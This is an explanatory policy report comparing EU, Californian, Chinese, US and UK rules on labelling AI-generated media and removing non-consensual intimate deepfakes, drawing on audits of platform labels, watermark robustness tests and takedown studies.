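Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans a narrow class of material. For most other synthetic media, from advertisements to invented news photographs, Article 50 requires companies to make it possible to tell that AI generated or altered a file. California and China have similar rules. This disclosure reaches the viewer only if the generator marks the file, the mark survives editing and uploading, and a platform looks for the mark and shows a label.

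### Signed metadata and invisible watermarks

Provenance metadata sits in the same file as a picture but apart from its pixels. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A generator that follows the standard attaches a record, called Content Credentials, that identifies the system that made the picture and carries a cryptographic signature. If someone later changes the picture or the record, the signature no longer matches, and software can detect the change. But the signature doesn't prevent anyone from deleting the whole record. People can also lose the record by accident when they take a screenshot, which saves only the visible picture in a new file.

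An invisible watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture or sound. The generator, or a program that runs after it, changes pixels or audio samples too slightly for people to notice, in a pattern that a matching detector can recognise. A well-made watermark can survive a screenshot or moderate compression.

Viewers need software to find C2PA metadata or an invisible watermark. Any platform can read C2PA metadata because the standard is public. Watermarks usually need a detector from the company that applied them. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, points out that a fact-checker therefore currently has to try each company's detector in turn. Even if every result is negative, the picture may be synthetic, because its generator may not have marked it or someone may have removed the mark.

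A positive result from a detector can settle a dispute quickly. In July 2026, Google's detector helped debunk a photograph that seemed to show a US senator in hospital, according to Wu and colleagues.

### Who has to mark, check and display

In the EU, providers must mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable format and make the output detectable. Deployers must separately disclose deepfakes to viewers. Both duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers had until 2 December to apply the marking rule to generators already on the market, according to Reed Smith (2026), a law firm. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *Google signs EU AI code as advertisers face 3% turnover fines* (2026). This is less than half the maximum for the AI practices banned under Article 5.

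Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but doesn't specify a method. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) concludes that no single technique yet meets all four requirements for media that can spread online. Companies that sign the code therefore commit to using signed metadata and an invisible watermark together.

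Signatories also commit to providing a detector, generally free of charge. If the general public may see a system's output, the company must give them access to the detector and delete each uploaded file as soon as the check ends. Marks should withstand compression, cropping, rotation, screenshots, and printing and scanning, as far as feasible. Companies must also assess how well the marks resist deliberate removal and forgery. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signal in the file that identifies the right detector.

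Nobody outside a company has to confirm in advance that its marks work. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out that Article 50 requires neither a shared test nor an independent audit. Under the code, companies use internal benchmarks and industry practice until recognised tests exist, so each has some freedom to choose a test that suits its own watermark. National authorities can demand the documentation and access to the detector, but they would usually do so after release.

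A September list from the European Commission (2026) names 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs. xAI, Midjourney and Stability AI are not on it. Article 50 still binds companies that have not signed, and they must show the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

The code specifies that deployers use an "AI" icon or an equivalent label that people can see when they first encounter the deepfake. Audio needs a short spoken disclaimer or another recognisable sound at the start. Deepfakes that are evidently art or satire need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. The visible label applies only to deepfakes and some published text, so a cartoon may need a hidden mark but not a visible one.

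The duty to label also has a large gap. Private users are not deployers under the AI Act, so a man who posts a fake picture of a coworker from his own account probably doesn't have to label it. The platform doesn't have to either, because under the Commission's final guidelines a service that only distributes other people's content is not a deployer. The code merely encourages platforms to preserve metadata. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) asks who is liable if someone strips a robust mark and spreads the unlabelled deepfake. Nobody may be liable under Article 50 if the provider's mark met the standard and the person who removed it was acting privately.

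California's AI Transparency Act gives platforms a duty of their own. It began as SB 942 in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed an expansion, AB 853, on 13 October 2025, according to LexBlog. The first duties took effect on 2 August 2026 and apply to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that these companies must embed a hidden mark giving the system's name, its version and the date. They must also offer a free public detector and let users add a visible label. If a company learns that a licensee has disabled the hidden mark, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

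Under the *California AI Transparency Act*, duties for large platforms and model hosts begin on 1 January 2027, and those for camera makers on 1 January 2028. Platforms will have to look for provenance data that complies with widely adopted specifications from a standards body. This covers C2PA metadata, but a platform may be able to comply without checking for each company's private watermark. State authorities can seek $5,000 per violation per day from developers, platforms and camera makers, but the Act gives individuals no right to sue.

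In August, California legislators were considering two bills that would change these rules. SB 1000 would remove the million-user threshold and the option of a visible label. AB 2713 would revise the platform duties so that provenance data stays intact when a user downloads a file.

China's measures took effect on 1 September 2025, before either of the Western laws. They require both visible and hidden labels, and they cover services that generate or distribute content. Services that distribute content must check files for marks and label what they find. Users have duties too, according to Paul Friedl's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

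| Actor | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer or app builder that offers a generator | Mark output and make it detectable, from 2 August 2026 (older systems from 2 December) | Hidden mark, optional visible label and free detector, from 2 August 2026, above one million monthly users | Visible and hidden labels, from 1 September 2025 |
| Person or business using the generator | Disclose deepfakes, from 2 August 2026, except in personal use | Licensees must keep the hidden mark working | Labelling duties |
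| Model host | No duty for storing other people's model files | From 1 January 2027, must not knowingly offer systems without the hidden mark | Covered if it also generates or distributes media |
| Content platform | Encouraged to preserve metadata and help users label | From 1 January 2027, detect standard provenance data and display it | Check for marks and label what it finds, from 1 September 2025 |
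| Camera maker | No duty | From 1 January 2028, let users include provenance data by default | Not covered |

The case for China's division of duties is that only the platform controls what appears beside a post, so even a perfectly marked video remains unlabelled if the platform ignores the mark. The main drawback is that a platform must recognise marks from many generators, including ones it has never dealt with, and will sometimes put a label on a genuine photograph. Published figures don't show how well Chinese services comply. Authorities sanctioned about 49,000 accounts in a 2026 enforcement campaign, but Wu and colleagues caution that this total covers every kind of illegal information, not just synthetic images.

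### Do generators mark their output, and do the marks last?

Any count of generators that mark their output depends on what the researchers accept as proof. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025), a study of image generators, accepted either a detectable mark in the image or a statement in the provider's documentation, which is weaker evidence. In October 2025, OpenAI said on its website that all videos from its generator Sora carried Content Credentials, but the version for software developers added neither these nor a visible watermark, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025).

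In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies with enough users to fall under California's law. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven companies appeared to have none. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator. The law did not immediately lead all of these companies to offer detectors, but the census took place soon after the duty began, so some may have caught up since.

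Even a working detector can miss AI-generated images after ordinary handling. EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification service of the European Broadcasting Union, found that Google's detector failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google-made image. It also warns that heavy compression or extensive editing can weaken the signal. In July, Reuters found that Meta's new detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that its watermark was designed to survive common edits, though heavy cropping could destroy it.

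These tests are too small to give a failure rate for any watermark. They matter because people crop and photograph pictures as they share them across phones and group chats, and may remove a mark without knowing it existed.

Deliberate removal is a harder problem. Wu and colleagues cite an August 2026 security paper by Cao and colleagues, whose technique removed watermarks from AI-generated images and was not specific to one generator. A forger might also copy a mark onto genuine photographic evidence to make it look synthetic, so the code requires companies to consider both copying and removal.

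Friedl argues that free public detectors make evasion easier, because someone can keep altering a deepfake until the detector no longer recognises it. He would give verified users, such as journalists, more access than the general public. The risk is real, but under restricted access the people most likely to need a quick answer, such as a local reporter or the person in the picture, might have to apply for permission while the image spreads. The code provides for public access to detectors for pictures, video and audio, and encourages companies to limit how many checks one user can run in a given period, which slows repeated testing without excluding anyone.

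A detector that looks for natural traces of AI generation doesn't need a mark. Nvidia released a demonstration of one for video in summer 2026, and EBU Spotlight had mixed results with it. The code makes such detection optional because its drafters considered it too unreliable. Friedl objects that it may be the only way to catch people who remove marks or use generators that never apply them. He is right that such detection is needed, but requiring it would not make it accurate, and a false result could discredit a genuine video.

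### What platforms do with a marked file

The Washington Post made a video with Sora in October 2025, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials and uploaded it to eight major platforms. None preserved the credentials in a form users could inspect. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, and viewers had to open the description to see the label, which read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

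At about the same time as that one-video test, Indicator ran a much larger one. It published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own generator.

Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, every platform except Instagram had improved.

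| Platform | Share of AI posts labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Most of the failures at the two best platforms, LinkedIn and Pinterest, came from mismatched metadata formats. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) explains that LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, because Meta used an older type of metadata that LinkedIn didn't read. Pinterest read Meta's format and OpenAI's but not the more complex version that Google used. Each platform therefore missed one of three companies, which is why each scored about two-thirds. Fixing this needs no new research. Generators could write both kinds of metadata, as IPTC recommends, and platforms could read both.

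Platforms can also read a mark without preserving or displaying it. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. A platform can read the data on upload, label its own copy of a video, and still discard the data. If someone then downloads the video and posts it elsewhere, the file will have no C2PA data, and the second platform will have to rely on the watermark.

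These results may already be out of date for some platforms. On 27 May 2026, YouTube began automatically labelling videos it detects as synthetic if the uploader has not disclosed this. PPC Land reports that both C2PA metadata and Google's SynthID watermark can trigger the label. OpenAI has also adopted SynthID, so one type of watermark now covers output from two of the largest companies. But RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) notes that nothing guarantees platforms will integrate a detector for every kind of mark, which may leave users to check for themselves.

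### Multiplying the steps

Losses at each step accumulate. Suppose, for example, that 70% of the synthetic images people post come from generators that mark their output. The true share is unknown because nobody can observe all the images that people make on private computers.

For a direct upload, Indicator's audit measures the remaining steps together by recording whether a label appeared. That requires the mark to survive the upload, the platform to detect it and the label to be visible. At LinkedIn's rate of 67%, 47% of all synthetic images would be labelled (0.70 × 0.67). At Instagram's rate of 14%, 10% would be.

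The Washington Post's test suggests, however, that a copy downloaded from one platform and posted on another will usually have lost its metadata, so its label depends on the watermark alone.

| Step, for a reposted copy | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The generator marked the image | 70% | Assumed |
| The watermark is still readable | 80% | Assumed |
| The second platform looks for it and finds it | 50% | Assumed |
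| The platform shows a visible label | 90% | Assumed |
| The viewer sees a label | 25% | Product of the four |

With these numbers, the result would rise from 25% to 36% if every generator marked its output, or to 50% if every platform looked for the watermark and found it. The assumed figures could be wrong, but the example shows that platforms can cancel much of the benefit of a law that binds only generators.

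The multiplication also wrongly treats deceptive images as typical. Someone planning a fraud can choose a generator that doesn't mark its output. If only 20% of deceptive images carried a mark, 13% would get a label at LinkedIn's rate. Indicator's tests are generous in the same way, because its staff used well-known generators and did not try to avoid a label.

### What viewers do with a label

Most evidence on viewers concerns whether they notice and understand a label. Dilrukshi Gamage and Arosha Bandara, researchers at the University of Colombo and the Open University, found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake, according to The Washington Post. The EU tested designs for its icon in several member states. PPC Land reports that people readily noticed all the designs but found those with explicit text clearer.

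These results don't show that a label changes what people believe about the subject or whether they share the post. A viewer who understands that a video of a politician taking a bribe is synthetic may still conclude from it that the politician is corrupt. Another may share it because it is funny or confirms a suspicion. A regulator that wants to reduce deception would need experiments that measure belief and sharing after people see the label, preferably on a real platform where they scroll quickly.

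A label on a particular file is more useful than a general warning that fakes exist. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Tordjman and colleagues in which 17 radiologists examined real and AI-generated X-rays. Before they knew the study's purpose, 41% recognised without prompting that ChatGPT's images were synthetic. After the researchers told them that some images were fake, they correctly told real from fake 75% of the time on average. With reliable labels, they would have known which images were fake.

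Incomplete labelling may lead viewers to treat unlabelled pictures as genuine. Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at Bauhaus-University in Weimar, warns that an inconsistent system "may have unexpected consequences on online trust". Suppose that 20 of every 100 pictures in a feed are synthetic, and that the platform labels 47% of those and none of the genuine ones. About 11 of the 91 unlabelled pictures are then fake, or 12%. That is lower than the 20% across the whole feed, but a viewer who trusts every unlabelled picture will still be wrong about one in eight. The unlabelled fakes will probably include the most harmful pictures, since their makers have the most reason to avoid a mark.

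Labels can also mislead people by making genuine material seem fake. After YouTube announced automatic labelling, Reddit users worried about false labels on conventionally edited videos and about how creators could appeal. When Google signed the EU code, it warned that too many overlapping labels and legal notices would make it harder for people to get clear context. Google has a commercial interest in lighter rules, but its concern is reasonable, because labelling every retouched photograph would not help people notice fabricated events.

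An "AI" label also describes how someone made a picture, while viewers usually want to know whether it is true. Leibowicz (2025), who interviewed 23 people involved in governing synthetic media for *Regulating Reality*, points out that people can deceive, defame and harass without using AI, so a misleading edit made in ordinary software may be just as harmful and carry no label. A correct label also doesn't excuse a false claim. In 2026, Chinese authorities detained someone who had published a fabricated video of a bridge collapsing in Chongqing, even though the post carried an AI label.

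### Why a label does little for a victim of NCII

The harm of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) doesn't depend on deception. If a man posts a fake nude of a coworker with a clear AI label, her colleagues still see her undressed, and the picture can still humiliate her or be used to threaten her. Viewers on deepfake forums usually know the pictures are fake and go there to see them. A label may help her convince an employer that the picture is fake, but it doesn't remove the picture or restore her control over it.

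Under the EU code, labelling a deepfake does not exempt a deployer from laws that require the consent of the person shown, nor does it legalise child sexual abuse material. For both non-consensual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, the useful measures are to stop the images from being made, remove them and find the people responsible.

A hidden mark could help with the last of these. California's mark identifies the generator, its version and the date, so the victim or the police would know which company to ask for account records. The free detector would let the victim check for the mark without hiring an expert, but she would have to upload an intimate picture of herself to a technology company, so the code's deletion rule is important. None of this helps if the picture came from an undressing service that already ignores Article 5, because it has no reason to obey Article 50 either.

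### Open-weight models can omit the mark

Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out any separate software that adds the mark, just as users switched off the safety filter on the first version of Stable Diffusion.

Signed metadata is also less secure when files are signed on a private computer. A signature is trustworthy only while the signing key stays secret, but software that signs files locally needs access to a key. Someone who extracted it could attach a valid signature to a false record. The EU code relaxes its key-security requirement for local systems where secure handling isn't possible, which leaves this risk in place.

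Developers could instead train the model so that its output carries a watermark without any extra software. The first draft of the EU code suggested that open-weight models include such marks in their weights, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The final version only encourages developers to add marks at the model level. Slaughter and May explains that this change fits Article 50, whose duties apply to AI systems, not models. A model might also lose its watermark if someone trains it further, since further training has weakened other safeguards in open image models.

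The Commission's guidelines apply Article 50 to open-source systems but exclude components, such as a model that isn't part of a complete system. A developer that publishes only weights therefore has no marking duty, while a company that builds an app on them does. This works for an honest app builder, which can add a watermark on its own server, but it doesn't reach someone who runs the model at home. For systems under open-source licences, the code only asks signatories to advise users in the documentation against removing metadata, because a contractual ban would conflict with the freedom to modify the software.

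California tries to close part of this gap through model hosts. From January 2027, AB 853 bars sites that offer a generator's source code or weights for download from knowingly offering systems that don't put the required hidden mark in their output. A host could test a model's standard output before listing it, but the test would not show what the model produces after a user changes the code or adds an adapter. A strict reading could also force hosts such as Hugging Face and Civitai to withdraw older image models that have no built-in watermark, including many that artists and researchers use lawfully. The rule applies only if a host knows the mark is missing, which softens it but also gives hosts a reason not to test.

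## Removal duties: the US Take It Down Act and the EU Digital Services Act

Labeling a picture leaves it online, but victims of NCII usually want it removed. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) gives platforms 48 hours to remove such a picture after the person in it asks. The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) covers every kind of illegal material but sets no fixed deadline for removal. It exempts hosts from liability for users' material they don't know is illegal, but requires them to accept reports. Only the largest services must look for risks before anyone complains.

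### What a US platform must remove

In May 2025 the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate images, real or synthetic, or to threaten to do so. Publishing a sexual deepfake of an adult carries up to two years in prison, and publishing one of a minor carries up to three. Making a deepfake without publishing it or threatening to publish it is not an offence under the Act. Agreeing to the creation of an image does not count as consent to its publication.

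The duties for platforms began a year later, on 19 May 2026. They apply to websites and apps that serve the public and either mainly provide a forum for users' material or regularly publish NCII as part of their business. Congress excluded internet access providers, email, and sites that mostly show material the operator has selected, such as a news site with a comment section. The FTC, which enforces the duties, lists social media, messaging, gaming and image-sharing services as examples of covered platforms. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, note that the definition seems to apply service by service, so the Act may cover a forum run by a company whose main business is something else.

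A valid request must be in writing and include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the picture, and a brief statement that the person shown believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual. Someone else may send it with that person's authority. The Act doesn't require requesters to prove their identity or show that the picture is fake, and they don't need an account on the platform. Within 48 hours of receiving the request, the platform must remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies".

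The Act takes its definition of an intimate picture from a 2022 law, which covers bare private parts, sexual fluids and sexually explicit conduct. That leaves out most pictures of adults in bikinis. In January 2026, however, Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced the Act, called many of the AI-generated posts on X a "clear violation" of it, according to CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent*. A woman can't use the Act to make a model host delete an adapter trained on her face, because the adapter is not a picture, though she might be able to report an explicit sample picture displayed beside it. The Act gives victims of voice fraud and political impersonation no right to removal.

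### A test of two reporting forms on X

Before the Act, victims could report a picture under a platform's own rules or, if they owned the copyright, under US copyright law. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the two routes on X in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*. They generated nude pictures of five women who do not exist, and used face recognition and reverse-image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, reported 25 of the 50 posts as copyright violations and the other 25 as non-consensual nudity, and tracked the posts for three weeks.

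X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the pictures in the other group and took no action against those accounts. "X responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies," the lead author, Qiwei Li, says in Hindi (2026), in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*

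Legal pressure is the most likely explanation, but the two groups differed in other ways. The copyright reports contained more text, because X had asked for additional information when the researchers tried a short version. The nudity form asked for official identification, which an invented woman doesn't have. X also handled the copyright reports in batches, removing all the pictures of one woman within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals may reflect only about five decisions. Even five removals against none is too large a difference to attribute to chance. The posts averaged about eight views each, and X might have reacted faster to a picture that was spreading.

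Copyright was never a good substitute for a right to removal. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so a victim may have no claim to a picture that someone else took or generated. X also gives the complainant's name and street address to the user who posted the picture, which could be dangerous if that user is a violent former partner.

In a pilot test, Li and colleagues found that reporting one copy of a picture did not lead X to remove another, even from the same account. The Take It Down Act now covers duplicates, and the FTC tells platforms that a victim does not have to report each one.

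No published study appears to have repeated the test since the Act's duties began. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported in January that X had apparently not answered requests to remove Grok's sexualised pictures, including requests from Ashley St. Clair, but this evidence was anecdotal and X did not yet have a legal deadline. Repeating the test would also be difficult, because a request under the Act must come from an identifiable person who believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual. Neither an invented woman nor a willing volunteer meets that condition. Researchers may therefore have to rely on platforms' records of genuine requests.

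### Enforcement since May 2026

Shortly before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and X, to remind them of their duties. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a check of 16 platforms' reporting forms between 12 and 19 May. All but Apple's App Store had some way to report a synthetic intimate picture. On five platforms, including Apple's, Indicator found no form for people without an account, although two of the five promised one from the day of the deadline. The check covered only the forms, not whether anyone read the reports or removed the pictures.

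The FTC (2026) then warned 12 companies that offer undressing tools that they appeared to be breaking the Act by not giving victims a way to request removal. In the template letter, dated 20 May, the FTC asks each company to get in touch within 48 hours to discuss how it will comply, but notes that the letter is not a formal finding.

This imaginative use of a removal law has a weakness. The Act fits an undressing site that displays its customers' pictures in a public gallery, but it fits much less well if the site sends the result only to the customer, because the victim then has nothing to find or report. A company could also comply by adding a form for removal requests and continue generating fake nudes.

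Platforms that break the rules face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counts as one violation, a platform that ignored 100 of them could owe about $5.3 million, which would close many small sites but matter little to Meta. When the duties took effect, advocates told Axios that strong implementation would depend on taking companies to court (Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026)). Four months later, the FTC was still inviting victims to complain about platforms that had missed the 48-hour deadline (FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026)).

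Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, told Indicator that she expected uneven enforcement, with few consequences for platforms close to the administration, particularly X. Giving one agency, the FTC, discretion over whom to pursue creates that risk. The Act does not give victims a right to sue a platform that ignores a request, so they depend on the FTC to act.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

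The hosting exemption in Article 6 of the EU law protects a company that stores users' material from liability for it, as long as the company does not actually know that the material is illegal. Once the company knows, it keeps the exemption only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the material or block access to it. If it loses the exemption, a court still has to decide whether it is liable under another law, such as a national privacy law.

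Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires every hosting service to let people report illegal material electronically. A report should explain why the material is illegal and give its exact location, and normally the reporter's name and email address. If a careful company could recognise the illegality without detailed legal analysis, the report counts as knowledge of it, and the company may lose its exemption from liability if it does not act promptly. A clear report of a fake nude therefore creates some of the pressure to remove it that X's own nudity form lacked, but the law sets no fixed deadline for removal.

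| | Take It Down Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Intimate pictures published without consent | Anything illegal under EU or national law |
| What starts the removal duty | A valid request from the person shown or a representative | Knowledge of illegal material, often from anyone's report |
| Deadline | 48 hours | None fixed |
| Copies | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical ones | No general duty to search for them |
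| User whose post disappears | No right to an explanation or appeal | An explanation, and an appeal except on small platforms |
| Duty before any complaint | To set up and publicise a request process | Risk assessment and reduction by very large services |
| Maximum penalty | $53,088 per violation | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these companies must assess the serious risks from how their services work and how people use them, including the spread of illegal material, gender-based violence, and harm to elections and public debate. They must take reasonable and effective steps to reduce those risks, for example by changing a feature, a recommendation system or a moderation process.

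The risk duties can address a problem that no individual report would reveal. If thousands of people report pictures made with the same editing button, a removal law requires the platform to handle each request, while Article 35 can require it to change the button. But the company writes the first assessment of its own risks, and the authorities may spend years disputing whether its response was good enough. Victims also can't check whether a platform has reduced risk adequately as easily as they can check whether it has missed a 48-hour removal deadline.

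### A generator built into a platform

Article 6 of the Digital Services Act protects a company that stores information "provided by a recipient of the service", meaning a user. That wording fits a picture that a user makes elsewhere and uploads, but it fits poorly when the platform's own generator makes the picture at the user's request, because the platform has then supplied most of what the victim objects to. The platform could answer that the user chose the photograph and the request. The better view is that the exemption shouldn't cover the platform's own output, but the text predates the boom in generative AI and doesn't settle the question.

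Very large services must also assess any new feature that is likely to have a critical effect on their risks before launching it. A generator that lets people alter strangers' photographs and post the results seems to qualify, and this is one of the issues in the Commission's open case on Grok and X. Article 35 mentions prominent markings on realistic fake images, audio and video as one way to reduce risk.

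These rules are harder to apply to a standalone generator. The Digital Services Act defines an online platform as a host that spreads users' information to the public, and an app that returns a picture only to the person who requested it may not meet that definition. The AI Act's ban on undressing tools fills much of this gap for nude pictures.

Under the Take It Down Act, a person shown in an intimate picture on a covered platform can ask for its removal, whether a user uploaded the picture or the platform generated it. But each request covers only that picture and its identical copies, and the generator may already have produced different ones.

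### Election guidelines

Most political deepfakes are not sexual, and some are legal, so a law that requires removing illegal material often has little effect on them. The duty to reduce risks to elections can still apply. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines on meeting this duty recommended that very large platforms and search engines clearly label deceptive synthetic media.

On 10 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of its election guidelines under the Digital Services Act, with comments due by 23 November. According to *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*, the update would suggest measures to deter manipulation, make recommendation systems safer, adapt to generative AI and better protect candidates. The guidelines describe how the Commission thinks companies can comply, but companies may choose other measures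 if they can show that they work.

This flexibility suits political material better than a 48-hour removal rule. A platform can reduce the harm of a fabricated speech by labelling it, recommending it to fewer people or showing a correction beside it, without having to decide whether it is satire or deception. But if a fabricated recording appears the night before a vote, the platform has little time to take any of these steps, and the guidelines do not cover ordinary phone calls such as the fake Biden message.

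### What a search of 200 small sites found

The EU's strongest duties do not apply to most sites that specialise in sexual deepfakes. Shultz and colleagues, at the German research group Agora Digital, point out that small sites are subject only to the reactive reporting system of Article 16. In late September 2026, they searched for the names of members of the European Parliament and found material still on and around such sites.

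The researchers used Google's search tools and sorted the results into five categories. They did not download or store any sexual pictures. One member could appear in several categories, so the numbers below add up to 104 although only 50 members were affected.

| What the search found under a member's name | Members |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual imagery still online | 8 |
| A "gateway" page linking to an undressing tool | 22 |
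| A live page about the member, source pictures, or a forum request | 11 |
| A search result for content that someone had removed or that may never have existed | 37 |
| A search result for a site that authorities had taken down | 26 |

The headline figure of one in six of the Parliament's women therefore combines different kinds of findings. The eight women with live sexual imagery are about 3% of the Parliament's women. Adding gateway pages, forum requests and other live pages raises the total to between 22 and 41 members, depending on how much the categories overlap. Some of the other results may come from sites that use politicians' names only to attract visitors.

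The search could also have missed a great deal, because it covered only pages that Google had indexed on the 200 chosen sites and could not find pictures in private groups or behind a login. The gap between women and men is too wide to dismiss as an artifact of the categories, since the search linked only four men to such material although the Parliament has more men than women.

A search result can affect the person it names even when no picture exists. A constituent who sees a politician's name beside the word "deepfake" may assume that there is a sexual picture of her. Shultz and colleagues cite research by HateAid, an organisation that supports victims of online abuse, which found that 22% of women politicians who had experienced digital violence had considered leaving politics.

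Search results that remain after authorities seize a site's domain are the easiest part to fix, because Google Search is already a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Results from one site still appeared for ten members almost four months after authorities seized its domain. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to remove every result for a domain once authorities seize it, instead of waiting for victims to report each address. This would restrict almost no lawful speech, and a search engine could restore the results if the domain later passed to a legitimate owner.

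Data protection law already forbids these sites from processing the politicians' personal data in this way but, like Article 16, it is hard to enforce because someone usually has to notice the page and complain, and the operator may be anonymous or abroad. The Take It Down Act helps only in part. It covers any site that regularly publishes NCII, however small, but the FTC still has to find the owner. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed deepfake forums in 2025, before platforms had any duty to remove pictures, so we can't tell from the growth they measured whether that duty works.

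### Hash matching and the picture nobody has seen

After a platform deletes a picture, the user who posted it can post it again the same day. Hash matching blocks the repost by comparing digital fingerprints, so the victim doesn't have to notice it. StopNCII is the main shared list of fingerprints for pictures of adults. The person shown selects the picture on her own device, which calculates the fingerprint and sends only that, so no stranger has to look at the picture. Participating companies then compare uploads with the list. NCMEC runs a similar service for pictures of minors.

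The FTC only suggests that platforms use such lists, but the UK has gone further. In May, the regulator Ofcom recommended in its *Statement* (2026) that certain services match uploads against a database at least as good as StopNCII's. The recommendation took effect on 30 September. It does not legally oblige a company to use this method, but according to SWGfL, the British charity that runs StopNCII, a company that declines must be able to show that its alternative is effective. When an upload matches, the service judges whether the picture is illegal, which leaves room to correct a mistaken or malicious entry on the list.

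In September, Ofcom opened an enforcement programme focused on adult and instant messaging services. By 26 October it had contacted 25 services it considered high-risk and opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026). Several services were adopting StopNCII, while several others had blocked visitors from the UK instead. Blocking stops most of a British victim's neighbours and colleagues from seeing the picture, but people elsewhere still can.

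Fingerprints of this kind can recognise a picture after small changes, such as a different file size. Li and colleagues warn that larger edits can prevent a match. A service can accept looser matches to catch more altered copies, but it will also flag more unrelated pictures.

The greater problem with synthetic media is that a newly generated picture has no earlier copy to match. A woman who sent an intimate photograph to a boyfriend usually still has it and can add its fingerprint to the list before he posts it, but a woman whose coworker puts her face on a nude body has never seen the picture and can add it only after finding a copy, usually after he has shared it. Even then, the list blocks only that picture, and the coworker can generate another with a different pose or background in less time than she took to report the first.

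Face recognition could find new pictures of the same woman, but a platform would have to scan the faces in everyone's uploads, a serious intrusion, and the scan would not show whether she had consented. Hash matching is therefore most useful for limiting the spread of a known picture, and a company that runs a generator has to prevent new ones from being made.

### Over-removal and false reports

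Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that NCII is a serious and gendered harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". The Act's incentives support part of that criticism, because a platform risks a large penalty if it leaves up a reported picture but is protected from liability if it removes a lawful one in good faith. Pfefferkorn told Indicator that this encourages platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never".

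She is especially worried about false reports against trans people, sex workers who publish their own pictures, and political speech. President Donald Trump told Congress in 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". According to Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, the Act contains no penalty for bad-faith removal requests and does not require platforms to offer the affected user an appeal. US copyright law, by contrast, lets the user contest a removal and makes people liable for knowingly false claims.

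The Act covers only intimate images, which limits this danger. A politician cannot use it against an insulting article or a fake picture in which he is fully dressed, and a platform can usually recognise such a request as invalid at a glance. The immunity is also limited to removals where the facts make it apparent that the image was published unlawfully, so a platform that deletes everything reported without reviewing it might not qualify.

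Requests to remove sexual satire or consensual pornography are harder to judge. The criminal part of the Act exempts pictures that are a matter of public concern and those that the person voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, but the removal part does not repeat these exemptions. A platform might receive a request about a nude caricature of a president, or one from someone who falsely claims to represent a porn performer. It has two days to decide and little reason to refuse.

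Supporters of a short deadline can reply that wrongly removing a lawful picture is easier to correct than leaving a fake nude up, because the platform can restore the picture but the victim can't make her colleagues forget what they saw. Li and colleagues cite evidence that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours, so even a platform that meets the 48-hour deadline may act after most people have seen the picture, and a longer deadline would make the law much less useful.

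The EU's safeguards show that quick removal can coexist with appeals. A host must normally explain a removal to the affected user. Larger platforms must also consider complaints and suspend people who often submit clearly unfounded reports. Congress could add similar rules and keep the 48-hour deadline, as long as the picture stayed down during the appeal. A performer would still lose some income while waiting, and a satirist's joke about an election might not be restored until after the vote.

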